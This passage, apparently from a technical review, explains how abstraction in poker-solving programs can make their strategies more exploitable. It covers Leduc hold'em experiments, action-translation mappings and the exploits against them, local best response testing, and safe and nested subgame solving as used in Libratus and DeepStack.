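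| J.Q.K | JQ.K | 401.3 | 340.3 |
| Full | J.Q.K | 491.0 | 482.7 |
| Full | JQ.K | 348.9 | 290.3 |
| Full | J.QK | 345.7 | 232.9 |
| Full | JQK | 459.5 | 328.8 |

If both players have the JQ.K view, the first player's strategy is exploitable for 272.2 millibets per hand. If both can also tell a jack from a queen, its exploitability is 359.9, about a third higher. Giving only the opponent the finer view raises exploitability slightly, to 274.1, and giving it to the first player as well accounts for the rest of the increase.

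Most refinements in the table help. When both players have the same view, telling them whether they hold a king cuts exploitability from 755.8 to 272.2, and going from J.QK to J.Q.K cuts it from 440.6 to 359.9. Of the five such single steps between the coarsest view and the full one, only the step from JQ.K to J.Q.K increases exploitability. But a designer who could not compute exploitability in the full game could not tell which step that was.

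### Adding a bet size

Waugh and colleagues found the same thing when they removed bets instead of merging cards. In their no-limit version, each player has 12 chips and can choose among 12 bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all-in (everything the player has left). The abstract games keep up to four of these sizes: half the pot, the pot, twice the pot and all-in. When a program faces a bet size missing from its abstract game, it maps that bet to a size it has. Waugh and colleagues chose the mapping rule so that every longer list of bets is a true refinement of a shorter one. A millibet here is a thousandth of one chip.

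| Bet sizes kept | Exploitability, both players restricted | Exploitability, only the first player restricted |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| Pot, twice pot, all-in | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 | 2.8 |
| Half pot, pot, twice pot, all-in | 94.0 | 0.4 |
| All twelve | 0 | 0 |

Adding a pot-sized bet to a game that had only all-in bets raises exploitability from 238.0 to 373.3. Adding a bet of twice the pot as well lowers it, but it stays above 238.0. It falls below 238.0 only when the game also includes a half-pot bet.

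The right-hand column is perhaps more surprising. A player who can only bet everything or nothing loses only 5.7 millibets if the solver trained him against an opponent with all twelve bet sizes. Having few bet sizes of his own therefore does him little harm in this game, and nearly all of the 238.0 comes from training against an opponent who also had few. Card abstraction shows the same pattern less strongly. The loss with J.Q.K is 55.2 millibets when only the first player has it and 359.9 when both do.

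### Two rows and four columns

Waugh and colleagues use a game written as a small table to explain how more options can produce a worse strategy. The row player picks A or B while the column player picks a, b, c or d. Each cell gives the amount the row player wins and the column player loses for that pair of choices.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

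Let p be the probability that the row player picks B. On average he wins 7 against column a, 2 + 8p against b, 8 − 3p against c and 6p against d. A column player who knows p will choose the column where he wins least. B does badly against c and A does very badly against d, so the row player does best when his average winnings against c and d are equal. Setting 8 − 3p = 6p gives p = 8/9 and a guaranteed average of 5.33. This is the equilibrium of the full game.

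Suppose a modeller leaves out columns c and d. Column a always gives the row player 7, and column b gives at least 7 as long as p is 5/8 or more. Any p from 5/8 to 1, including the true answer of 8/9, is therefore an equilibrium strategy for the row player. In the full game, these strategies guarantee between 3.75 (at p = 5/8) and 5.33.

With more computing power, the modeller puts column c back. The row player now has a reason to play B less often, because B yields only 5 against c, but he still needs B often enough to deal with column b. His expected payoffs against b and c are equal when 2 + 8p = 8 − 3p, so the only equilibrium has p = 6/11, or about 0.55. In the full game, a column player can respond with d and hold him to 36/11, or about 3.27. That is worse than he does with any equilibrium strategy from the coarser game.

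Column c is a real threat, and a player should take it into account. But if the model includes c and still omits d, the move that punishes A, the row player switches from B to A to avoid c and is then exposed to d.

Meanwhile, the model's estimate of the game's value improves. It is 7 for the row player with two columns and 6.36 with three, while the true value is 5.33. Judging the models by how well they predict the value would favor the three-column model, although it produces the weakest strategy.

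Giving the player himself extra moves can do similar harm. Suppose the model contains only row B and column c. The row player must play B, which guarantees him 5 in the full game. If the model also includes row A, he will choose A, because it earns 8 against c and B earns only 5. But always playing A guarantees him nothing in the full game, where the column player can answer with d. The extra row lets him exploit the column player's restriction to c, which exists only in the model.

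The same thing probably explains why the fully informed player in Leduc does so badly (491.0 millibets) after training against a J.Q.K opponent. When that opponent holds an unpaired queen, it must respond to a bet in the same way whether the shared card is a king or a jack. A player who sees the shared card can learn bets that exploit this, but those bets are mistakes against a real opponent, who can also see the card.

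### Equilibria that tie in the model

In the game with columns a and b, p = 5/8 and p = 8/9 are both correct solutions, because each earns 7 against the restricted opponent's best response. The columns that would separate them are missing, so which one a solver returns depends on details of its algorithm. In the full game, however, one is optimal and the other guarantees 1.58 less.

Larger abstract games often have ties of this kind, so a weak result might be bad luck when the same abstract game has a much better equilibrium. Waugh and colleagues tested this with a second linear program, which finds the equilibrium of the abstract game that is least exploitable in the full game. The last column of the first table gives the results.

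For some combinations, the result depended heavily on which equilibrium the solver happened to find. With a fully informed player and a J.QK opponent, the solver's strategy gives up 345.7 millibets, while the best equilibrium gives up 232.9. But choosing the best equilibrium does not remove the pathologies. When both players have the J.Q.K view, even the best equilibrium gives up 357.7, still far more than the 272.2 of the coarser JQ.K game. For a fully informed player facing a J.Q.K opponent, choosing the best equilibrium reduces the loss only from 491.0 to 482.7.

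Searching for the best equilibrium is also of little practical use, because it takes as much work as solving the game with an unabstracted opponent. Anyone able to do that much work would do better to solve that game instead.

### When refinement cannot hurt

Waugh and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that refining a player's abstraction never makes that player's equilibrium strategy more exploitable if the opponent is left unabstracted, with every distinction and action of the real game. The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which both players have perfect recall.

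In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has the best worst case of all the strategies available to the player. When the opponent has every real strategy, a strategy's worst case is the same in the abstract game as in the full game. Exploitability is the gap between the full game's value and that worst case, so solving the one-sided game gives the player the least exploitable strategy that his abstraction can express. If he refines his abstraction, he keeps all his old strategies and may gain new ones. His best strategy is then at least as good as before, so exploitability cannot rise.

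The matrix game illustrates the theorem. Against all four columns, a row player who has only B is guaranteed 5. If he also has A, the solver finds p = 8/9, which guarantees him 5.33. If column d were missing, the solver would still maximize his worst case, but only against the other three columns, so the theorem's argument would fail.

In the first table, the rows with a full-view opponent follow the theorem, with exploitability falling from 219.3 to 126.3, 55.2 and 0 as the first player learns more. The player at 219.3 bets the whole first round without knowing his own card, yet his strategy is less than half as exploitable as that of the fully informed player who trained against a J.Q.K opponent (491.0). The informed player could have played every strategy open to the blind one, as well as the equilibrium of the full game, but nothing in the training favored those strategies.

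Solving a game with one full-size player usually takes too much computation, as Waugh and colleagues point out. Where it is feasible, the theorem allows a cleaner measurement of how valuable a piece of information is. Fujii (2023), in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values*, applied it to Goofspiel, a game in which two players bid cards for prize cards revealed one at a time. He hid different combinations of four facts from one player, left the opponent unabstracted, and approximated an equilibrium for each of the sixteen combinations. Averaged over the orders in which the player might learn the four facts, the current prize card and the prizes still to come were each about three times as valuable as the opponent's remaining cards or the score. These last two each made little difference alone but could matter considerably alongside the other facts. A designer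 who tested distinctions one at a time might therefore discard some that are valuable in combination.

### Full-size limit hold'em

Waugh and colleagues found pathologies in Leduc hold'em using ordinary poker abstractions. They had designed neither the game nor the abstractions to produce them, so they expected pathologies to be common in larger games too. Testing this in Texas hold'em required a way to compute a best response, but a program that visited every state of limit hold'em once would take about ten years, even at three billion states per second.

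Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reorganized the calculation. Their program steps through the hand following only the bets and the shared cards. At each point it keeps a list of how likely the opponent is to have reached that point with each possible private hand. The list is the same for all of the up to 1,326 hands the best-responding player could hold, so the program computes it once and reuses it. When a hand ends, the program sorts the possible hands by strength and goes through them in order, keeping running totals of how many opposing hands are weaker or stronger, instead of comparing every possible pair. It also merges situations that differ only in suit and divides the work among many processors. The calculation took 76 days of processor time, which a cluster could finish in one day.

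With this method, Johanson and colleagues measured more than three dozen limit hold'em strategies, the first such measurements for the full game. Finer abstractions generally gave less exploitable strategies. A follow-up, *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012), reports that pathologies were not common with the usual ways of grouping hands. So the expectation from Leduc was too pessimistic, at least for merging cards in limit hold'em. This may be because each refinement of a large abstraction changes relatively little, while separating the jack from the queen changes a great deal in a game with three ranks. Neither study tests that explanation or rules out pathologies in any particular case.

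They did find a related problem, which they compare to overfitting in machine learning. As CFR runs on an abstract game, its strategy keeps getting closer to an equilibrium of that game, but it can become more exploitable in the real game. The extra computation fits the strategy more closely to an opponent who sees only buckets.

The 2011 measurements also showed that a less exploitable strategy does not always do better in a tournament. This helps explain why the assumption about finer abstractions lasted so long, since competition results were the main evidence for it. In his master's thesis, *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games*, Waugh (2009) had already played 25 Leduc strategies against one another, one for each combination of the five views. Exploitability correlated only weakly with where a strategy finished, at 0.15 when he ranked strategies by total winnings and 0.30 when he eliminated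 the weakest one at a time. The fully informed strategy trained against a J.Q.K opponent came second in total winnings. The strategy with no information about its own card, trained against a fully informed opponent, came second to last in both rankings.

Waugh's explanation is that none of the players in such a tournament looks for weaknesses. They play fixed strategies and profit only when an opponent makes a mistake, meaning a move that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. To measure the loss from such mistakes, he computed the most that each strategy could lose to an opponent playing an equilibrium of the full game. The fully informed strategy trained against a J.Q.K opponent could lose about 14 millibets per hand to an equilibrium player, but it loses hundreds to a best response. Tests against equilibrium players would have revealed almost none of this weakness,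 because they don't look for the weaknesses that a best response exploits.

### Training against a best response

The theorem about unabstracted opponents suggests a remedy for both pathologies and overfitting, if solving the one-sided game is computationally feasible. CFR-BR, which Johanson, Bard and colleagues introduced in 2012, makes it feasible for limit hold'em. This method sharply lowered exploitability in the comparison of twelve card abstractions.

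Ordinary CFR stores a running strategy for each player, and an unabstracted opponent's strategy would be as large as the game itself. Johanson and colleagues noticed that the opponent doesn't need a stored strategy. CFR approaches an equilibrium because each player's average regret shrinks towards zero, and any other way of keeping regret low works as well. An opponent who plays a best response in every round has no regret, because no other strategy would have earned more. So the abstracted player can update his strategy with CFR while the opponent computes a fresh best response each time. The usual bound on CFR's regret then limits how far the abstracted player's average strategy is from the best he can do, and this bound depends only on the number of information sets in his own abstraction.

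This solves the storage problem, but time is still a problem because one best response takes 76 days of processor time and the algorithm needs a great many. In the practical version, each round therefore covers only a small part of the game. The program draws one early public event at random, such as a particular flop, and computes a best response only for the play that follows it. It uses that response to update the abstracted player and then discards it. For the play before the flop, a tiny part of the tree, the opponent keeps an ordinary strategy and improves it with CFR. Johanson and colleagues prove that this hybrid opponent's regret also shrinks, so with high probability the abstracted player's average strategy still approaches the least exploitable one its buckets allow.

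The method works because a program can find the opponent's best reply without a model of how opponents behave. In poker, it does this by searching the game tree and adding up chips. The equivalent in a debate would be to cluster one side's utterances and let the other side say anything.

### Error bounds

All of these results come from measuring exploitability after solving a game. It would be more useful to know in advance how much an abstraction can weaken a strategy. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) gives an upper bound on this loss for abstractions that merge information sets, including those in which players forget what they knew earlier.

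They require that when an abstraction merges two information sets, each ending reachable from one can be paired with an ending reachable from the other. On the paths to two paired endings, the opponent must make the same moves from the start of the game, and the player must make the same moves from the merged point onwards. Both conditions apply to moves as the abstract game describes them. Card games suit this requirement fairly well because the legal bets do not depend on the cards. Debate probably suits it less well because a reply that refutes one utterance may have no counterpart against another.

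Kroer and Sandholm allow three kinds of error between paired endings. The payoffs may differ, chance may lead to the endings with different probabilities after the merged point, and the player's beliefs about which position he is in may differ between the merged sets. Each of the player's information sets contributes a term to the bound: twice the sum of the payoff and chance errors, plus the error in beliefs, weighted by how likely play is to reach that set. The bound adds up these terms over the player's successive decisions. If the players use an equilibrium of the abstract game in the full game, neither can gain more than this total by changing strategy. A version of the theorem also covers strategies that are only close to equilibrium, such as those that CFR produces, by adding their remaining regret to the bound.

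In one of Kroer and Sandholm's small examples, a payoff difference of 1 that arises half the time counts as 0.5 in the bound. A total difference of 0.2 in the chance probabilities counts as 2, because the bound multiplies it by 10, the largest payoff in that part of the game. Merging situations with slightly different odds can therefore make the bound much larger even if it hardly changes the right way to play.

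Earlier bounds for abstractions with forgetting were much looser. They grew with the number of information sets in the whole game, while this one grows with the number of decisions a player makes in a single play. They also used the largest possible payoff error, however unlikely. Under that rule, a pair of aces is as different from a pair of kings as from a pair of twos, because in both cases the winner changes against at least one opposing hand. Weighting the errors by their probability makes aces and kings much more alike.

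Kroer and Sandholm tested their bound in a small poker game played with dice. The bound ranged from roughly equal to the regret they measured to about a hundred times as large. At its loosest, a bound of one chip on what an opponent could gain would correspond to an actual gain of a hundredth of a chip. That is often too loose for choosing between two abstractions. The gap also explains how error bounds and pathologies can exist together, since a refinement may lower the bound on exploitability while the actual exploitability rises.

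Finding the abstraction with the best bound is hard. Kroer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether an abstraction of a given size can meet a given bound is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This holds even for a game with one player and a tree only two levels deep. They also describe an easier case, in which the program merges information sets at a single level, the sets differ only in the players' earlier actions, and payoffs are on the same scale. The problem then becomes a form of clustering, where the distance between two sets is how much merging them increases the bound. A fast algorithm can find a grouping whose bound is at most twice the best possible.

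Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský (2018), in *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games*, argue that requiring matching futures rules out so many mergers that the abstractions it allows are too large to be useful. They instead start with almost any coarse abstraction and repair it during the calculation. Their better algorithm, based on CFR+, tracks how fast regret falls. If it falls more slowly than theory guarantees for the full game, some of the merged information must have been important, and the algorithm restores that information to the players.

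This process provably converges to an equilibrium of the full game, wherever it starts. In their most favourable experiment, Čermák and colleagues reached their target accuracy using an abstraction with only 0.9% of the original information sets. The algorithm finds which distinctions between situations matter by checking its progress against payoffs in the original game. It also keeps every legal action, so its strategies need no rule for interpreting moves missing from the abstraction.

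## No-limit betting: what happens when the opponent makes a move you left out

In no-limit hold'em, a designer has to leave out moves as well as merge cards. A player with a $20,000 stack can choose among thousands of bets at a single decision, while the abstract games that competition programs solve contain only a handful. A program can always look up what to do with its cards, because every hand belongs to some bucket, but it has no stored response if an opponent bets an amount that never occurs in the abstract game.

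### Why a few pot fractions, and which ones

Designers usually define the bets they keep as fractions of the pot, because the fraction determines how often a call must win to break even. A player who calls a half-pot bet risks 1 chip to win 3, so he must win a quarter of the time, whether the pot holds $10 or $10,000. The figure is a third for a pot-sized bet and two fifths for a bet of twice the pot. A few fractions therefore cover a wide range of break-even points at every stage of a hand.

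Each extra bet size greatly increases the number of possible betting sequences, because a hand can contain several bets. A sequence of six bets can take 2^6 = 64 forms with two sizes, 729 with three, and 4,096 with four. Many researchers settled for the smallest useful set of actions: fold, call, bet the pot, or go all-in. Adding half-pot and double-pot bets improves play considerably. Li, Fang and Huang (2024), in *RL-CFR*, cite an experiment in which a program with both extra sizes won 0.096 big blinds more per hand than one without them.

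Brown and Sandholm point out in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* that choosing bet sizes well is a circular problem. A designer has to leave some bets out to solve the game, but can hardly know which bets matter until it is solved.

### Translating an unexpected bet

Suppose the pot is $100, the abstract game contains bets of $50 and $200, and the opponent bets $80. The program has to translate the $80 bet into one it has a strategy for.

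The early programs treated an unfamiliar bet as the nearest known size by ratio. The program compares the bet with each known size, divides the smaller amount by the larger, and picks the size with the higher ratio. For an $80 bet between known sizes of $50 and $200, the ratios are 50/80 = 0.625 and 80/200 = 0.4, so the program responds as if the opponent had bet $50. The border between two known sizes is the square root of their product, here $100, so a $99 bet counts as $50 and a $101 bet counts as $200.

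An opponent who knows where the border lies can profit from it. Suppose he holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and no betting follows. At equilibrium, the other player calls a bet of x times the pot with probability 1/(1 + x), because a bluff then breaks even. He calls a half-pot bet two thirds of the time, a pot-sized bet half the time, and a double-pot bet one third of the time. With $100 in the pot, the program treats a $99 bet as a half-pot bet and calls it two thirds of the time, but it treats a $101 bet as a double-pot bet and calls it only one third of the time. So the opponent should bet $99 with his unbeatable hands and $101 with his worthless ones. On average, he then wins $66 on top of the pot with an unbeatable hand, instead of about $50, and $33 with a bluff, instead of nothing.

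Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, proposed choosing at random between the two neighbouring sizes. If the real bet b lies between a smaller size a and a larger size c, the weights are

(a/b − a/c) / (1 − a/c) for the smaller size and (b/c − a/c) / (1 − a/c) for the larger.

For the $80 bet these are 0.5 and 0.2. The program scales them to add up to 1, then treats the bet as $50 with probability 0.71 and as $200 with probability 0.29. A bet that is in the abstract game still maps to itself with certainty, and the program's response no longer jumps at a border.

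These weights come from a plausible notion of similarity, with no argument from the game itself. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, found the earlier mappings highly exploitable and replaced them with the pseudo-harmonic mapping. If A and B are the neighbouring sizes and x is the real bet, all as fractions of the pot, the program treats the bet as A with probability

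f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

and otherwise as B. For the $80 bet, A is 0.5, B is 2 and x is 0.8, which gives (1.2 × 1.5) / (1.5 × 1.8) = 2/3.

The formula follows from the simple game with unbeatable and worthless hands. The program should call with probability 1/(1 + x), but it only has strategies that call with probability 1/(1 + A) or 1/(1 + B). Mixing them with weights f and 1 − f gives the right rate if f/(1 + A) + (1 − f)/(1 + B) = 1/(1 + x), and solving for f produces the mapping. In the example, the program calls with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, and 1/(1 + 0.8) is also 5/9. The formula also covers bets smaller than any in the abstract game, with a check counting as a bet of zero. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) gives the example of a $100 bet into a $500 pot when the abstract game includes only a check and a quarter-pot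 bet. The program treats this bet as a check one time in six.

Real hold'em is more complicated than this small game, so the mapping is only a sensible guess there. Ganzfried and Sandholm report that the mapping was much less exploitable than its predecessors and did about as well as they did against programs from the 2012 competition. They also found that a program can play better if its abstract game includes some inferior bets and leaves out some optimal ones, a paradox like the pathologies in Leduc hold'em.

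### When the program has the wrong pot

Translation also affects decisions later in the hand, because the program continues in the abstract game as if the opponent had made the translated bet. From then on, the pot in its model differs from the actual pot.

In an example game with $1,000 stacks, each player has put in $20, so the pot is $40 and each player has $980 left. The program's model includes only pot-sized and all-in bets, and the program treats any other bet as whichever of the two is closer by ratio. The border between them is √(40 × 980), or about $198, so the program treats a bet of $190 as a bet of $40 and calls. The real pot is now $420, but in the model it is $120 and each player still has $940. After the next card, the opponent bets $600, which is close enough to his remaining $790 to count as all-in. In the model, the program must pay $940 to win $1,060, which requires a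 47% chance of winning. In reality, it must pay $600 to win $1,020, which requires only 37%. The program therefore folds hands with a 37% to 47% chance of winning, although it should call with them.

Schnizlein and colleagues built an opponent that plays this way without looking at its cards. The opponent stays in until the flop. If the program doesn't bet on the flop, the opponent makes the largest bet that the program will treat as pot-sized, and then the smallest one that the program will treat as all-in. With blinds of $1 and $2, it won $27 per hand from a program that used the nearest ratio. The winner of the previous year's competition, which used the same kind of translation, had beaten the runner-up by only 22 cents per hand. Against randomized translation, the card-blind opponent lost $5.66 per hand.

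Another of their opponents used the same strategy as the program, but bet as much as possible within each range with the best quarter of its hands and as little as possible with the rest. It won $5.42 per hand against nearest-ratio translation and $1.50 against randomized translation. Two ordinary opponents, which bet 75% or 125% of the pot but were not designed to exploit the translation, came out within a few cents of even, so a normal match would not have revealed the weakness. However, Schnizlein and colleagues developed a method that works out a program's nearest-ratio translation with high accuracy in fewer than 100 hands.

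In their view, merging bets is more dangerous than merging cards. An opponent who knows that the program treats two hands alike can't choose which one it gets, and he would also have to know how it plays that bucket before he could profit. With bets, he can choose whichever merged move suits him, and he needs to know only that the program treats them alike. If they are right, clusters of arguments are closer to merged bets than to merged cards, because the opposing debater chooses the words. A debater who knew that the other side gave the same reply to two versions of an objection could use the version that the reply fails to answer.

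### A lower bound on exploitability

These tests used opponents built to exploit particular weaknesses. Finding the worst case requires a best response, which is infeasible to compute in a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a test that needs less computation, called local best response.

The tester can ask a program how it would play any hand in any situation. At the start, every two-card hand the program could hold is equally likely. Each time the program acts, the tester multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would have acted that way with it. This keeps the probabilities exact, without merging any hands. On its own turn, the tester calculates how much each option would earn if both players only checked and called afterwards, and chooses the one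 that earns the most.

Say the pot is 10 chips and the tester wins 40% of the time against the program's current range of hands. Checking is then worth 4 chips. Suppose a 10-chip bet would make the program fold 60% of its hands, and the tester would beat the remaining hands 25% of the time. Betting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 chips, so the tester bets.

Because the tester follows the rules of the game, its average winnings can't exceed those of a true best response, so they are a lower bound on what the worst-case opponent could win. A bad result for the tester is only weak evidence that the strategy is hard to beat. The tester looks only one move ahead and tends to make large bets too early, so it usually does much better if it has to check and call through the first two rounds.

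Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean; Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in the 2016 competition; and a program whose abstraction merges no cards but includes only pot-sized and all-in bets. The table gives the tester's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Options open to the tester | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | No merged cards |
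|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot and all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| All bets in the program's own abstract game, last two rounds | 4,743 | 4,789 | not tested | not tested | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |

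All four competition programs lost more than 3 big blinds per hand in the tester's best setting, while a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. In the competition matches, the top three programs had finished within 0.024 big blinds of one another. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, although Slumbot had beaten it.

Most of this loss came from merged cards. The 2014 Hyperborean lost 4,789 thousandths when the tester used only bets in Hyperborean's abstract game, where no translation takes place. Giving the tester 56 bet sizes did not increase this loss. Even a tester that could only fold or call won money from these programs, because it knew its own cards exactly.

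The program in the last column removes that weakness. A full best response that uses only the program's own bets can win just 90 thousandths per hand from it. But its detailed description of the cards leaves memory for very few bet sizes, and the tester wins 2,403 thousandths per hand by using bets that the program leaves out. Randomized translation reduces this to 1,981, which is still more than twice what a player loses by folding every hand. With a fixed amount of memory, a designer can describe either the cards or the bets in fine detail, and in 2016 either choice left a program far more exploitable than one that folds every hand. Lisý and Bowling concluded that closely approximating an equilibrium in the full game would need a substantially different approach.

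### Solving the rest of the hand again

The successful approach computes a new answer during the hand. When an opponent bets $101, the program adds that bet to its game and solves everything that can happen after it. The program doesn't need to translate the bet, and because it solves only the rest of the hand, it can often avoid merging cards too. In a game with hidden information, however, solving one part separately can make a strategy worse.

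Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain why with a game called Coin Toss. Only the first player sees how the coin lands. She can sell the coin, which on average earns her $0.50 if it landed heads and costs her $0.50 if it landed tails. Or she can play, in which case the second player guesses how it landed. She loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong.

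If he always guesses heads, she sells heads, plays tails and averages $0.75. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Whichever side the coin lands on, playing then earns her the same as selling, so she averages $0. If the selling prices were swapped, he would have to guess heads three quarters of the time. His best guess therefore depends on what she could have earned by selling, even though he never guesses when she sells. This is why a poker program, unlike a chess program, can't ignore branches that the players didn't take.

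Suppose he has a poor strategy for the whole game, such as one from an abstraction. Brown and Sandholm call this a blueprint. In this blueprint, she plays three quarters of her heads and half of her tails. When she plays, he guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits $1 otherwise. The simplest way to improve his guessing, called unsafe subgame solving, is to assume that she follows the blueprint. The coin would then be heads 60% of the time when she plays, so he should always guess heads. But she can respond by playing only with tails, which earns her $0.75 on average, up from the $0.50 she could make against the blueprint, so the change makes him more exploitable.

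In the safe version of the calculation, she can take a fixed payment instead of entering the subgame (the part of the game being solved). The payment equals the most she could have earned there against the blueprint, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. If his new strategy gave her more than that with tails, she would enter with tails and take the payment with heads, and he would end up worse off than with the blueprint. He can always avoid this by playing the blueprint, so at the solution she earns no more than the payment with either side, and his exploitability can't rise. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses the same guarantee to define a safe method, and calls a subgame with such extra choices a gadget game.

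This condition only prevents harm, so he could, for instance, go on forfeiting a quarter of the time. Later methods aim to improve on the blueprint. Maxmargin measures how far her earnings fall below the payment for each side of the coin, and makes the smaller of the two gaps as large as possible. Reach subgame solving also counts what she gave up by not selling. With heads she could have sold for $0.50, so he can let her earn up to that much when she plays heads and concentrate on tails.

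| Second player's strategy | Guesses heads | Guesses tails | Forfeits | Most she can average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% | 25% | 25% | $0.50 |
| After unsafe solving | 100% | 0 | 0 | $0.75 |
| After Maxmargin | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | $0.375 |
| After Reach solving | 25% | 75% | 0 | 0 |

Unsafe solving often works well in poker, but it can also make a strategy much more exploitable. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in a version of hold'em that ends after the flop. With 200 buckets for the flop, unsafe solving reduced exploitability from 284 thousandths of a big blind per hand to 66. With 30,000 buckets, unsafe solving raised it from 41 to 397, while the basic safe method lowered it to 23 and the best variant to about 9. Ganzfried and Sandholm had also shown, in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, that re-solving the end of a game could produce highly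 exploitable strategies. Claudico, the first program to play a large no-limit match against professionals, combined abstraction with unsafe solving, according to Schmid, and lost by more than 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

### Answering a bet that the blueprint lacks

Safe solving requires knowing what the opponent could have earned against the blueprint, but the blueprint has no response to a bet of $101. Brown and Sandholm estimate this amount using what the opponent could have earned from the bets in the abstract game. The program then looks for a response that makes the unexpected bet no more profitable than those bets. If the opponent makes another unfamiliar bet later in the hand, the program repeats the procedure, which is why they call it nested solving.

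This gives up the strict guarantee, so Maxmargin's strategy could be more exploitable than the blueprint. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, its exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing only the subgames. The estimates can be good even if the strategy behind them is bad. In the same flop game, an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game gave an estimate of 35 thousandths per hand for the second player's equilibrium winnings, close to the correct figure of 37. Yet the first player's strategy from that abstraction lost 112 thousandths per hand against the opponent strategy that best exploits it. Brown and Sandholm find that a good estimate usually requires only a few near-optimal bets in the abstract game.

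A direct test compared nested solving with pseudo-harmonic translation. One player could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, and the other player's strategy lacked the three-quarter bet. Neither player's cards were merged, so exploitability came only from the missing bet. The restricted player's exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand with translation and between 119 and 150 with nested solving, depending on the variant. Leaving out one size between two familiar ones therefore caused a large loss with translation, and re-solving removed about nine tenths of it.

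Brown and Sandholm's program, Libratus, used a blueprint for the first two betting rounds. When the third round began, it solved the rest of the hand without merging any cards, then solved it again after every later bet by the opponent. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. DeepStack, developed independently, re-solves at every decision from the start of the hand. *DeepStack* (2017) names this as the main difference, since Libratus still relied on abstraction early in the hand. A program can't solve to the end of the hand from the first round, so DeepStack stops partway and uses a neural network to estimate the values there.

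Re-solving still requires action abstraction. Within each subgame, the program considers only a few sizes for its own bets and the opponent's future bets, plus the bet the opponent has actually made. If the opponent later makes another unfamiliar bet, the program has to calculate again, but it no longer uses the wrong pot size.

### Letting a program choose the bet sizes

Since the program builds a new tree at each decision, it could also choose new bet sizes each time. Li and colleagues trained a neural network to do this. The network receives what both players can see: the shared cards, the chips and the betting so far. It returns up to three raise sizes between zero and five times the pot. Fold, call and all-in are always available. CFR then solves the resulting subgame to determine how often to make each bet.

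To train the network, the program solves each subgame twice, once with the network's bet sizes and once with a default set of half, one and two times the pot. The reward is the difference in expected winnings. This avoids the circular problem of choosing bets before the game has a solution, but it takes a lot of computation. Training used about 20 million such comparisons.

Li and colleagues compared RL-CFR with their own copy of ReBeL, a strong program with fixed bet sizes, using the same network to estimate values in both. RL-CFR won by 64 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 600,000 hands. It also beat Slumbot by 84 thousandths, while the copy of ReBeL beat Slumbot by 18 and the original ReBeL, with more training, had beaten it by 45. With three well-chosen bets, RL-CFR also beat a program that chose among six fixed sizes besides all-in, while using about two thirds of its computing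 time.

The gain in exploitability was much smaller. On more than 10,000 randomly generated river situations, RL-CFR's exploitability was 17 thousandths per hand, compared with 20 for the ReBeL copy. This measurement also excludes any harm from bet sizes chosen earlier in the hand. The reward measures expected winnings within a solved subgame, so training doesn't directly reward the network for handling bets that the subgame omits.

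These methods assume that a bet is a number between two other numbers. Kim and Sandholm (2026) point out that much abstraction work is specific to poker and propose a method that applies to other games. They treat each action as a word and records of play as text, then use techniques that give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. This suits debate better than a scale of bet sizes does, but it is unclear whether debate actions that appear in similar contexts also have similar consequences. In Li and Huang's poker test, similar descriptions were a poor predictor of similar consequences.

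### What re-solving requires

A program that re-solves needs an exact model of the rules because it has to list what either player could do after the new bet, including bets that nobody has made before. This is trivial in poker, where the rules allow any amount between a minimum and the remaining stack, and the effect of each amount on the pot is simple arithmetic.

It also needs a fast way to evaluate the positions where the calculation stops. At the end of a hand, a program only has to compare the cards and count the chips. Evaluating an earlier position is harder because a position with hidden cards has no fixed value. Li and colleagues give the example of a player who goes all-in with a jack against a queen. At equilibrium this position is worth −1 chip to him, since the opponent folds half the time. If he goes all-in whatever his card, the opponent should always call, and the same position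 is worth −3. In *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the calculation stops, so the program must prepare for all of them. A program using this method on four processor cores beat two earlier top programs.

Finally, the subgame must be small enough to solve while the opponent waits. Li and colleagues report that no-limit programs generally have a few seconds per decision and typically run 100 to 1,000 iterations of CFR in that time.

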